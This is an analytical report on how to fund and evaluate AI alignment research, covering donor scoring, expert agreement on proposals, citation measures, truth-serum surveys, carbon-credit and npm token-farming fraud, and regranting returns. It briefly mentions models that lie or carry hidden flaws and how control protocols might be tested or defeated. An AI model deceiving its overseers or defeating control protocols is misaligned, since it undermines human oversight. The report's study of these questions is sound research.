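Laboratory experiments produce cascades fairly reliably. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt had students take turns guessing which of two urns was in use. Each student saw one private draw from the urn and heard the earlier guesses. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier draws had made one possible, and some of them settled on the wrong urn.

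Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts ran a much larger experiment, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Over 14,000 people on a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some saw only the songs. The others were split at random among eight "worlds" and also saw how often people in their own world had downloaded each song.

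Seeing the counts made popular songs more popular and made it harder to predict which songs would succeed, since different songs became hits in different worlds. The songs that did best among people who saw no counts rarely did badly among people who saw them, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere. Both effects were stronger when the site listed songs in order of popularity, as GiveWiki listed projects in order of support. Judging research is different from choosing music, though, and a donor with $10,000 to give has more reason to think than someone downloading a free song.

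In *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics* (2014), Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues gave money to a random half of 200 projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter that had no backers yet. About 70% of the projects they gave to went on to attract other backers, compared with 39% of the rest. Because the researchers chose at random, their gifts were not evidence of quality. Larger gifts had little more effect than small ones, so the effect came mostly from someone having given at all.

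Copying can also be informative. In *Rational Herding in Microloan Markets* (2012), Juanjuan Zhang and Peng Liu found that lenders on the site Prosper favoured loans that others had already backed. Early support attracted more followers when the borrower had a poor credit grade, apparently because people assumed that the first lenders knew something reassuring. Copying that took account of such reasons predicted repayment better than blind imitation did. Lenders soon learn whether a loan is repaid, but donors to alignment research may wait years to learn whether they were right.

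Donors to public goods may give less when others have already given more, which is the opposite of herding. Gordon Burtch, Anindya Ghose and Sunil Wattal (2013) found this pattern on a site where readers paid for journalism. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) describes a related problem among AI safety funders. Each funder waits for another to pay so that it can save its own money, and the researchers go without. A good scoring system would have to reduce this waiting without encouraging donors to copy each other.

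### What the score should reward

Rewarding popular bets is the surest way to encourage donors to copy one another. In 2026, Manifund built a demonstration that scores funders as if they had bought shares in five AI safety organisations. According to *Impact markets made concrete*, the demonstration assumes that each organisation sells a fifth of itself in its first round and a slightly smaller fraction every year after that. The money raised in each round then sets the value of all earlier shares. By this measure, the Long-Term Future Fund's $343,000 gift to MATS in 2022 would be worth over $4 million. Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn rank highest.

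Commenters objected that this measures how well a funder anticipated other funders, not how much good the work did. Lightcone's value fell in the demonstration because Coefficient Giving had cut back its support. Manifund replied that the signal isn't useless, because big funders judge a project's impact before they pay. It also wants to add cost-effectiveness estimates.

Funders can also raise their own scores under this method by giving again. In Manifund's example, a donor, Ben, gives $800,000 in the first year, and a second donor gives $1.5 million in the next, which raises Ben's stake to $1.2 million. If Ben had given the $1.5 million himself, his original stake would have risen by the same amount. As the field's dominant funder, Coefficient Giving may owe part of its lead to its own later grants.

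Scores can also reinforce mistakes that donors and evaluators share. GiveWiki recruited its evaluators from its own networks, and many of its donors came from the same community. If both groups overrate one kind of research, the donors who overrate it most will get the best scores, and those scores will draw more money to it. GiveWiki offered to calculate separate rankings for funders who preferred their own evaluations, which would at least have shown where evaluators disagreed.

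Giving early donors more credit discourages both waiting and copying. But GiveWiki never subtracted points for failures, so donors had a reason to give early to every project. Under the score that ignored gift size, a donor who made the first gift to each of 88 new projects, at $10 each, would have spent $880 and earned the largest share of the credit for every success.

A better rule would give credit only for improving on what others already believed. The economist Robin Hanson proposed one called a market scoring rule, in which people state probabilities instead of giving money. Someone who changes the group's estimate of a project's chance of success from p to q scores ln(q ÷ p) if the project succeeds and ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)) if it fails.

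Suppose the group gives the theory project a 10% chance, and Dana raises this to 30%. She scores 1.10 if the project succeeds and −0.25 if it fails. On average, she gains 0.15 if the true chance is 30% and loses 0.12 if it is 10%. Someone who agrees with the group scores zero. A sceptic can also earn credit by lowering the estimate, whereas GiveWiki could never credit sceptics because it recorded only gifts.

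Even under this rule, people who know Dana's record might defer to her too much. A site could collect everyone's estimates before showing any of them, as in the majority vote of 100 donors, and only then weight them by track record.

### How many past bets does it take to tell skill from luck?

Even a well-designed score has to distinguish skilled donors from lucky ones. Suppose one in ten of an average donor's alignment grants succeeds, compared with one in five of a skilled donor's. Each dollar the skilled donor gives is then worth twice as much on average.

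A reasonable test would mistake an average donor for a skilled one at most 5% of the time and recognise a skilled donor at least 80% of the time. Meeting both conditions takes 78 finished grants, with a pass mark of 13 successes. An average donor would reach that mark 4.5% of the time and a skilled donor 81% of the time. Testing for an exceptional donor, whose grants succeed three times in ten, would take 25 grants, with a pass mark of six successes. Testing for a donor whose success rate is only 1.5 times the average would take about 270 grants.

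A donor making five grants a year would need nearly 16 years to make 78 grants, plus five more to see the results if they all took as long as the theory project. GiveWiki's November 2023 round rated 21 projects. If evaluators had marked them only as successes or failures, even a donor who had backed all 21 would have had too few results for the shortest of these tests. GiveWiki's graded credits carry more information than success-or-failure marks, but many donors had backed the same few projects, so luck affected their records in the same way. The trial score that counted only the past year's gifts would have made the records even shorter.

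Ranking many donors at once makes luck a bigger problem. If 92 average donors each have ten finished grants, there is a 69% chance that at least one has four or more successes and so looks four times as skilled as normal. To keep the risk of mistaking even one of the 92 for a skilled donor to 5%, the test would need about 200 grants per donor.

A shorter record still gives some evidence. Suppose one donor in ten has the exceptional 30% success rate and the rest are average. A donor with three successes in ten grants then has about a one-in-three chance of being exceptional, up from one in ten. Their next recommendation is therefore worth reading carefully, but the record is too weak to justify following it unread.

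Manifund advises donors to consider who has made the best returns, but a single success can greatly distort a record. Manifund's favourite example is Timaeus, a research group that studies how models' abilities develop during training. Manifund's regrantors gave Timaeus $143,000 in 2023, and in 2026 it merged into Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant. *When you donate can matter more than where* credits Timaeus with a fifth of that grant and calculates a 53-fold return, or $7.6 million, which is more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regrantors had given away in total.

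The regrantors may well have had good judgement, and Timaeus's founder says their money let the work start months earlier. But a funder with no special skill who makes 50 grants, each with a 2% chance of a success on that scale, has a 64% chance of at least one. The size of the return also depends on how much of Resolution's grant is credited to Timaeus. If the share were a twentieth, the return would be about 13-fold.

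Manifund says in *Who we'd like as regrantors* that it still wants people who have made good calls to get more money to give away. A record of many small forecasts would show skill sooner than a record of grants. Someone can estimate the chances of 78 proposals in a few weeks without spending any money, and some of the questions, such as whether a team will publish its planned experiment, have answers within a year. But such forecasts test whether a person can predict which work will get done, which may be a different skill from predicting which work will matter.

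Large funds have longer records than individuals. Manifund suggests in *What happened to impact markets?* that it may be better able to compare funds than the organisations they support. A fund that makes 100 grants a year would make enough for the 78-grant test within its first year, but it would still have to wait for the results, and the staff who chose those grants may have left by then.

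## Can anyone tell afterwards which alignment research was valuable?

Donor scores, retroactive awards and impact certificates all depend on people who can judge the value of finished work. They have to find out whether the result is right, whether it mattered, and whether someone else would have produced it anyway.

### What an evaluator has to establish

Theorems are the easiest results to check. Proof-checking software can confirm every step, although it can't confirm that a theorem's assumptions describe real AI systems. Experimental results are harder to check because researchers often have to test a method on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave. A lie detector that catches 95% of the lies from such a model may catch few from a model that learned to lie by itself. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, point out that detecting deception depends on working out what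 a model believes and intends, and nobody has known correct answers to check those judgments against.

To judge whether a result mattered, an evaluator usually has to estimate harm that didn't happen. Suppose ten companies adopt a control protocol that halves each one's yearly chance of a serious incident, from 2% to 1%. The chance that none of them has a serious incident in five years is 61% with the protocol and 36% without it, so a clean record is only weak evidence that the protocol works.

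Other researchers may also have been about to reach the same result. Suppose the tool project succeeds and its $100,000 of benefits arrives evenly over five years. If another team would have released an equally good tool a year later, the project deserves credit only for the first year's $20,000, which is less than the $50,000 it cost. An evaluator who checked only that the tool worked and that people used it would pay for the full $100,000, five times too much.

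Funders of free software have met the same difficulties. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, by dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, concludes from Optimism's first four funding rounds that paying afterwards reduces uncertainty, but that it is still hard to tell how much a project achieved, what caused the improvement, and how to compare different kinds of project. These difficulties arose even though most of the projects had users who could be counted.

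### How often experts agree

Baig, Joren and Benton ran the most direct test of expert judgement in the field, but it used proposals, not finished research. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 alignment research questions, covering AI control, ways of supervising models more capable than their supervisors, and the study of deliberately misaligned models. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four people scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

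When the researchers worked alone, their preferences between two proposals matched 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Discussion didn't help overall, since agreement with researchers outside the conversation was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only when the researcher reported strong confidence, which happened in 65 of the 353 comparisons.

Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from the clearest cases, the 92 pairs that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimated that other experts would agree with the labels 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. The other models were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would usually score between 40% and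 60%, so small differences between models mean little.

The experts may have done badly partly because they were rushed. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that they had about ten minutes to read and discuss each proposal, which matches the published schedule of 150 minutes for every 15 proposals. A careful grantmaker would spend longer on a $100,000 decision and could question the applicants.

Judges this unreliable give researchers little reason to do better work. If a funder offers $100,000 for the better of two projects and the judges pick correctly 53% of the time, doing the better project raises a team's expected reward by only $6,000. At 77% accuracy, the difference is $54,000.

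Recordings of the discussions suggest that waiting for results would probably remove less than half of the disagreement. In 32% of cases, one person had misread the proposal, both found it confusing, or one didn't know about earlier research. More time would fix most of those. In another 23%, the researchers disagreed about how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave, and a finished experiment would settle some of these. In 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Finishing the work would show whether it succeeded but not how important it was.

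NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice tested how consistently reviewers judge papers by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about accepting 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2021 they disagreed about 23% of 882 papers. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree about 37.5%. In both years, rerunning the reviews would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. These papers covered every topic in machine learning, and the committees judged them before anyone could see what they led to.

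The 2021 NeurIPS committees agreed on 77% of papers, the same rate as the experts in TASTE. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because chance alone would produce about 62% agreement at NeurIPS, where committees reject most papers, but only 50% in TASTE. On the other hand, Baig and colleagues had removed the close calls from TASTE, while the NeurIPS committees had to decide on every paper.

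In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, compared reviewers' scores with how often the papers were later cited. They found no correlation among the accepted papers but some among the rejected ones, and concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying strong ones. A retroactive funder whose evaluators had the same abilities could avoid paying for bad alignment research, but it would struggle to pay 30 times as much for a breakthrough as for a solid paper, which is what the theory project would need.

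Retrospective reviews of grants in AI safety are rare. *2018–2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees: How did they do?* (2021), by the forecaster and researcher Nuño Sempere, reviewed 23 grants totaling $804,000, many of which had supported independent AI safety research or training. Sempere rated 11 at least as successful as expected and six as disappointing or unsuccessful. He found very little information about the other six, which had received 36% of the money. His ratings are one person's comparison of results with expectations, so they don't show whether the work was valuable or would have happened without the grants. The missing information is a problem for any retroactive funder, because people who have already spent a grant have little reason to document what came of it.

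Evaluators can also have a stake in the answer. dwddao and colleagues cite research on tobacco, where studies funded by tobacco companies were about 90 times as likely as other studies to find no harm. Many of the people best able to judge alignment research work for AI companies, or for organisations that apply to the same funders as the researchers they would be judging.

### Citations, later grants and bets

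If direct judgement is this unreliable, a funder may prefer something it can count, most obviously citations. *TastyBench*, a test of whether AI models can recognise promising machine-learning research, ranked papers by how quickly they gathered citations. It measured this speed as the slope of a straight line fitted to citation counts from fixed periods, though the researchers suspected that the measure was flawed.

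Early citations are an especially poor guide to the value of novel work. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) found in *Bias Against Novelty in Science* that highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the most cited 1%, but tended to gather fewer citations in their first few years. A funder that paid according to three-year citation counts would miss some of the papers it most wanted to reward.

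Citations also measure influence whether it is good or bad. Work on reinforcement learning from human feedback is very heavily cited, although its overall benefit is disputed. A paper showing that a promising idea fails may save ten teams a year of work each but get few citations, because nobody builds on an idea that doesn't work. Citations are easy to fake, too. In *Google Scholar is Manipulatable* (2024), Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues describe inventing a scientist and buying 50 citations for $300.

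Later funding rounds give an answer sooner, but they show what the next funder thought of the work rather than how much good it did. Commenters saw the same weakness in Manifund's scores for funders. In alignment research the next funder is often Coefficient Giving, so a measure that looks like a market price, such as the mark-up on Timaeus, may reflect one organisation's opinion.

Prediction markets can bring in more opinions, and they work fairly well for the narrow question of whether a published finding will hold up when someone repeats the study. *Predicting Replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined four projects in which researchers bet on this question for findings in the social and behavioural sciences. The markets correctly predicted the results for 73% of 103 findings.

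An alignment fund could copy this cheaply by opening a market on each of 100 experimental papers, paying laboratories to repeat ten chosen at random, and settling only those ten markets. Traders wouldn't know in advance which ten, so they would have a reason to think about all of them. That would help establish whether results are right. But a market on whether a paper mattered would need someone to decide the answer, and if a panel votes on it five years later, traders will try to guess what the panel will like.

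### Asking AI models

AI models can also forecast what a grant will change. The funder picks an outcome that anyone can check, such as whether two outside laboratories will build on the theory project's proof by 2031, and asks a model how likely it is with and without the grant. If the forecasts are 2% without the grant and 12% with it, the $100,000 raises the probability by ten percentage points, which is one expected success per million dollars.

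Only one of those two forecasts can ever be checked. If the funder pays, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise, so a model could predict outcomes very well and still be wrong about the effects of grants. To check the effects, the funder would have to choose at random among similar proposals and compare the results. The outcome also has to be public, which brings back the preference for visible work.

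Models seem able to judge research only when it produces a number, such as a test score. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) asked human experts and models which of two ideas had scored better in published tests. The ideas might be, for example, two ways of getting around a model's safeguards. On language-processing research, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance, while a model with extra training and access to related papers was right 64.4% of the time. The proposals in TASTE have no test scores to predict, and there the models did worse than the experts.

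In Deep Funding, people train models to divide money among the software that Ethereum depends on. Open Source Observer (OSO) announced it at the start of 2025 as a collaboration with Vitalik Buterin, Gitcoin and others, and Buterin explained the idea in *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* (2025). Human jurors compare a small sample of projects two at a time and say which contributed more, and by how much. Competing models each propose a complete division of the money, and the organisers favour the models that best fit the jurors' answers.

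The comparison uses logarithms, so "four times as valuable" counts as two doublings. Suppose jurors say that project A is worth four times as much as B, B twice as much as C, and A only twice as much as C. The first two answers imply that A is worth eight times as much as C, which conflicts with the third. The division with the smallest squared errors changes all three answers by the same factor, making A worth about 2.5 times as much as B, and B about 1.3 times as much as C. A, B and C then get 58%, 23% and 18% of the money.

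The saving in human time could be large. The 60 or so projects in the Alignment Project's first round make 1,770 possible pairs. If jurors spent ten minutes on each project in a pair, as in TASTE, comparing every pair would take 590 hours, and comparing 100 pairs would take about 33 hours.

But a model that is scored on matching the jurors does better if it copies their mistakes, such as any tendency to overrate visible work. Models can also learn the wrong lesson from correct answers. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the experts' choices, the models often relied on crude rules, such as favoring techniques a particular researcher seemed to like. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave by up to 25 percentage points.

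There is some reason to expect improvement. Fable 5 scored 48% with little reasoning and 60% with the maximum, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs that answered different research questions, which are closer to the choices a funder faces. But Deep Funding for alignment research would still start from human comparisons, which were barely better than chance until researchers set aside the ones they weren't sure about.

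### Paying for honest opinions when nobody knows the answer

Evaluators on a panel may also hide their real opinions. Someone who privately admires an unfashionable theorem may vote with the majority, and a funder can't penalise them for it without knowing the right answer. Drazen Prelec proposed a way around this in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004).

Each person gives their own answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then scores

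ln(share of people who gave it ÷ average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer earns points if it is more common than people predicted. Everyone also earns or loses points according to how accurate their own predictions were.

The method works because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose we ask a large group of experts whether a published theorem about debate has proved valuable. They all know that 40% of experts would say yes if it were valuable and 10% if it weren't, and they think both cases equally likely beforehand. An expert who leans towards yes then puts the chance that the theorem is valuable at 80%, and predicts that 34% of the group will say yes. One who leans towards no puts the chance at 40%, and predicts that 22% will say yes.

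| The theorem is in fact | Share saying yes | Average prediction | Score for yes | Score for no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable | 40% | 26% | +0.42 | −0.20 |
| Not valuable | 10% | 23% | −0.83 | +0.16 |

Experts score higher on average when they answer honestly. An expert who leans towards yes can expect to score 0.17 by saying yes and −0.12 by saying no. An expert who leans towards no can expect −0.33 by saying yes and 0.02 by saying no.

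The table also shows how a minority can be right. Most experts say no in both rows, so a majority vote would always reject the theorem. But if the theorem is valuable, more experts say yes than the group predicted. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing this "surprisingly popular" answer.

John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) used the scoring in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists. They told some respondents that a donation to charity would depend on their truth score. In that group, 1.7% admitted to having falsified data, compared with 0.6% of the others. These psychologists knew the answer but were reluctant to give it, so the result may not carry over to evaluators of a theorem, who may be willing to answer but not know.

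The method breaks down for alignment research partly because Prelec's proof assumes a large group with shared expectations. Perhaps ten people can judge a given theorem about debate, so each of them moves the result by ten percentage points.

Small groups are also easy to manipulate. Suppose four of ten evaluators answer yes, and a friend of theirs answers no but predicts a yes share of 0.1% instead of 22%. This lowers the average prediction and raises the score for each yes answer from 0.42 to about 0.96. If predictions count as much as answers, the friend loses about 2.0 points and the other four gain about 2.2 in total, so the five can share a small profit.

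The most serious problem is that the scoring rewards people for reporting what they believe, so it helps only if their beliefs are correlated with the truth. In the example, experts were four times as likely to say yes to a valuable theorem as to a worthless one. If instead 26% said yes to a valuable theorem and 24% to a worthless one, which is closer to what the unfiltered TASTE scores suggest, a funder would need about 2,900 evaluators to tell the two cases apart reliably. And if the whole field overrates one kind of research, the scoring will reward its members for reporting that mistaken view.

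### Carbon credits and fake software

A weak measure does more damage once money depends on it, because people start to produce whatever scores well on it. Carbon offsets are the largest example of payment for a counterfactual. A forest protection project sells credits for the emissions it prevents, calculated by subtracting the deforestation that happened from the deforestation that would have happened without the project. The latter is an estimate, and for years developers had considerable freedom in making it. If a forest would have lost 100 hectares without the project, but the developer claims 300 and the actual loss is 90, the project sells credits for 210 hectares after saving 10.

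*Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) compared each of 26 forest projects in six countries with a synthetic control made from similar unprotected areas. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. For the 18 projects with enough data, only about 6% of the 89 million credits they expected to issue by 2020 matched a real reduction.

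Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, pooled studies of over 2,000 projects of many types and concluded that less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions, with a figure of 25% for avoided deforestation. The two forest estimates differ fourfold, partly because they cover different projects, so even careful evaluators with satellite images disagree about the extent of over-crediting. Alignment research has no equivalent of satellite images or of a nearby unprotected forest to use as a comparison.

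*Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examines chemical plants that earned carbon credits for destroying waste gases that warm the climate. Once the plants could earn more credits by producing more of these gases, all of them increased production to unprecedented levels. Paying alignment researchers for every dangerous behaviour they find and remove would create a similar temptation, because they can train the behaviours into a model themselves.

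The tea project shows how quickly this can happen when no person checks the claims. It planned to pay the maintainers of free software in its own cryptocurrency, according to a score called teaRank. Like Google's original ranking of web pages, a package's score rises when other important packages depend on it. The developers launched a trial version in early 2024, when the tokens couldn't yet buy anything.

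People flooded npm, the main JavaScript package registry, with empty packages that depended on their own projects. Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues identified 71,710 of them, or 2% of all packages on the registry, in *Exploring the Susceptibility to Fraud of Monetary Incentive Mechanisms* (2025). They checked 100 at random and found no mistakes. In November 2025, Amazon's security team reported more than 150,000 in *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign*.

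tea's designers had expected this. They had set secret limits on how many packages could depend on one project and how long a chain of dependencies could be, and flagged anything above them. Attackers could get round the limits by staying just below them. They also sent hundreds of requests to popular projects, asking the maintainers to add a file that would have named the attacker as the owner.

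The fake packages distorted the measure even for people who had nothing to do with tea. Researchers often treat the packages with the most direct dependents as a sample of trustworthy software, but 532 of the top 1,000 were now part of the attack. When Swierzy and colleagues also counted indirect dependents, none of the top 1,000 were part of it.

Swierzy and colleagues contrasted tea with Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which had €17 million to spend on free software in 2024. They judged the fund much harder to cheat, but they only thought through possible frauds and didn't test any. The fund's staff and outside experts review each application for up to six months, and it pays as the work reaches agreed milestones. It doesn't publish the details of its reviews. It pays for planned maintenance, so it avoids having to price past work.

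Their advice for the fund would suit any retroactive funder. They suggest looking at how a measure has changed over the years, because a long history is hard to fake, and investigating inconsistencies, such as many dependent packages but few downloads. They also suggest starting from a list of projects known to be genuine and counting only the links that come from them. An alignment fund could likewise count how much known research groups use a paper instead of its total citations, though this would undervalue people whom those groups had never heard of.

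### Which alignment research can be judged, and when?

How well an evaluator can judge alignment research afterwards depends mostly on the kind of work. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) distinguishes "number-go-up" tasks, whose results anyone can check as a number, from the rest. Its examples include resistance to attacks on a model's safeguards, small exercises in training a model, and auditing games, in which one team hides a flaw in a model and another has to find it, so the right answer is known. It is much harder to judge whether a safety technique will still work on more capable models. The times below are rough estimates.

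| Kind of work | Is the result right? | Did it matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a model's safeguards | Days: others repeat the attack | Months: developers fix the weakness or don't |
| Tools and datasets | Weeks: others run them | About a year: evaluators can see who uses them |
| Training methods with a numeric test | Weeks or months, for current models | Unclear until someone tries them on more capable ones |
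| Control protocols | Months: people try to defeat them | Perhaps never, since a clean record proves little |
| Interpretability findings | Months or years: researchers use them to predict or change what a model does | Years |
| Theorems | Weeks or months: others check the proof | Five years or more, if anyone builds on them |
| Arguments about future risks | Not until such systems exist | A matter of opinion until then |

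Retroactive payment works best for the work at the top of the table, but that work is also the most likely to have happened anyway. A task with a clear score attracts many teams, and frmsaul recommends giving such tasks to AI models, even ones that people don't fully trust, because anyone can check the result. As that becomes common, being the first to reach a good score will be worth less. Human researchers would still have to decide which scores are worth improving, and no score measures how well they make that decision.

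For theorems and interpretability, a funder could pay separately for what it can check soon and what it can only judge later. The theory project had a one-in-four chance of producing a published proof within two years and a one-in-ten chance of turning out to be valuable by year five. Instead of promising $3 million at the end, the funder could promise $400,000 for a checked proof in year two and another $2 million if the proof turned out to be valuable. Its expected spending would still be $300,000, but because some of the money would come earlier, investors who want a 30% annual return would pay about $113,000 at the start instead of $80,800, enough to cover the project's $100,000 cost. However, the funder would sometimes pay $400,000 for a correct proof that nobody uses, and it would have to describe the theorem precisely enough that a team couldn't collect the money by proving something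 easier.

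## When do these mechanisms beat grants, regranting and prizes?

If experts can't reliably judge finished alignment research, waiting for results may not lead to better choices than deciding in advance. The case for the four mechanisms therefore also depends on how well funders' current methods work.

### Expert grants

An expert grantmaker costs little compared with the money they hand out. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a manager at Coefficient Giving estimates that a new recruit would move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Salary and overheads of $300,000 would be 1% of the smaller sum. The estimate comes from a recruitment post, so it may be too high. Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion for 2026 is about $14 million for each of the 70 staff counted in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, though some of them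 presumably don't make grants.

The difficulty is finding the people. Coefficient Giving extended its application deadline because too few people had applied, and it often hires fewer than it planned. It can take people straight from university, but only as many as its experienced staff can manage. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money for the field may take years to spend. (80,000 Hours gives careers advice, and Coefficient Giving is its main funder.)

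Scott Alexander doubted that the shortage was so severe. He named five organisations that he thought could use an extra $10 million, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to allocate millions of dollars using common sense. The manager replied that some of these groups wanted to rely less on Coefficient Giving, some would spend the money usefully but not well enough to meet its standard, and others were waiting for a review. New staff would also spend much of their time finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far more work per dollar than answering applications. Investors in impact certificates could in theory do this searching, but they rarely did in Manifund's trials.

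Expert grants can be fast. Coefficient Giving confirmed a $160 million grant six weeks after a first conversation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Open competitions take longer. The UK AI Security Institute closed applications to the Alignment Project on 10 September 2025, planned to reach decisions by 19 November, and announced the winners in February 2026.

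The competition did save applicants some work, because the institute asked only 101 of the 800 or more for a full proposal (*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). If a first application takes a day and a full proposal takes a week, applicants spent about 10,400 hours, roughly a third of the time it would have taken them all to write full proposals.

*What's wrong with grantmaking* argues that a single application combines three jobs: working out what the field lacks, designing a project and showing that the applicant is the right person to run it. Paying after the work is done settles whether the applicant could do it, but not whether the field needed it.

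Grantmakers can also fund things they later regret. One commenter on the recruitment post thought Coefficient Giving's own grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

### What conventional public funding changed

Some causal evidence on ordinary grants comes from free software. In *Measuring the Invisible*, Domenech Burin (2026) studied four early recipients of money from Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund: the main package libraries for Python and Ruby, the data-transfer tool curl and the programming language Fortran. The paper compares their 12 code repositories with 62 similar ones that the fund had not supported, using a form of synthetic control, the method used to study Optimism's awards.

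The funded repositories recorded about 144% more code changes than expected, 176% more accepted contributions and 249% more new problem reports. The number of contributors hardly changed, so the money seems to have paid for more work from existing contributors. The number of problems resolved did not clearly rise, and new releases may have fallen by almost half, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

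These estimates are very uncertain. Domenech Burin tested seven outcomes, and only the rises in code changes and problem reports would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. Domenech Burin also works for the agency that runs the fund. Shortlisted projects that narrowly missed funding would have been a better comparison group, but those projects had not agreed to the use of their data.

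A contract that pays for maintenance should produce more code changes, so the study mainly confirms that recipients did the work. Like the studies of Optimism's awards, it doesn't show how valuable the work was or whether another method would have chosen better projects. For an alignment funder, the study shows that advance payment produces activity, which is a poor measure of value.

### Regranting

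Regranting uses the judgement of people who have other jobs and can make grants without an application round or a committee. In the 2025 cycle, which ran until June 2026, 13 regrantors gave away about $2 million. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants from that cycle. About half were for $5,000 or less, and only one reached $200,000. According to Manifund, Longview rarely considers grants below $200,000.

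Small early grants can matter a lot. In 2023 two regrantors gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, then an idea for a game, and $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher. According to Manifund, Neuronpedia now provides interpretability software that DeepMind and Anthropic use, and Bloom's grant funded six months in which he released a widely used library of tools. Both projects later attracted larger funders or employers.

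Most of the recent money has gone to safety work other than alignment research. The eight largest recipients of the 2025 cycle received about $1.1 million, of which roughly $880,000 went to strategy research, training, community infrastructure and communication, including a feature film. Regrantors also fund people they know. Two of the four who supported Lightcone noted possible conflicts of interest, though such conflicts are easier to check when every grant is public.

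Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000. That is plausible, but it limits how far regranting can grow. The 13 regrantors gave about $154,000 each, so distributing $100 million at that rate would take about 650 regrantors. Manifund's more ambitious plan for 2026 was for $5 million, with $200,000 each for 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each for 20 others to start with.

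### Was the Timaeus grant worth $7.6 million?

Manifund's strongest evidence that its regrantors choose well is the 53-fold return it calculates on their $143,000 grant to Timaeus. *When you donate can matter more than where* gets that figure by dividing a fifth of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, by the full $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Only $108 million of Resolution's grant is certain, and the other $52 million depends on its hiring and computing needs. Manifund also assumes that Timaeus sold the same number of imaginary shares every year. If it had sold a fifth of itself in each of the four years, new investors would have diluted the early stake.

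| Assumption | Return | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's own calculation | 53-fold | $7.6M |
| Counting only the certain $108 million | 36-fold | $5.15M |
| Selling a fifth of Timaeus every year | 27-fold | $3.9M |
| Both changes | 18-fold | $2.6M |

All four figures reflect one funder's spending decision, though even the lowest would be an excellent return on an investment. The $160 million is a budget for salaries and computing power, not a price for finished research. If Resolution could do the same work for half as much, Timaeus would look half as valuable by this method.

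Manifund also picked the example after seeing how it turned out. Its regrantors have backed 201 projects, and a fair estimate of their skill would value all of them, including those that led nowhere. Its next-best return on paper was about tenfold, on $335,000 for Apollo Research. Manifund calls that grant less exciting because other funders had already given Apollo $2 million.

It is also unclear how much difference the early money made. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Timaeus $455,000 later in 2023, so the group might have formed anyway. If the head start its founder described was three months, and only three of the 34 months between the grant and the merger are counted, the 53-fold return falls to less than fivefold. Manifund thinks a three-month head start is worth more than this, because the leading AI company may be only three months ahead of its rivals when AI takes over AI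 research. That argument works only if the head start from 2023 lasts until then.

Manifund believes that regrantors' public comments also helped Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If so, the early money was more important, but the later funding was not an independent check on the regrantors' judgement. The regrantors did not decide independently of each other either. According to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*, two of them added money partly because a third, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, had endorsed the project.

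A reader of the Timaeus analysis suggested a simpler way to reward early donors. If a small funder gives a project $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later gives it $500,000, then $50,000 of the larger grant would repay the small funder. Small funders would then have a reason to look for projects that Coefficient Giving might support, instead of leaving such projects to it. A fund that recovered half of what it granted each time could eventually make $2 million of grants from $1 million.

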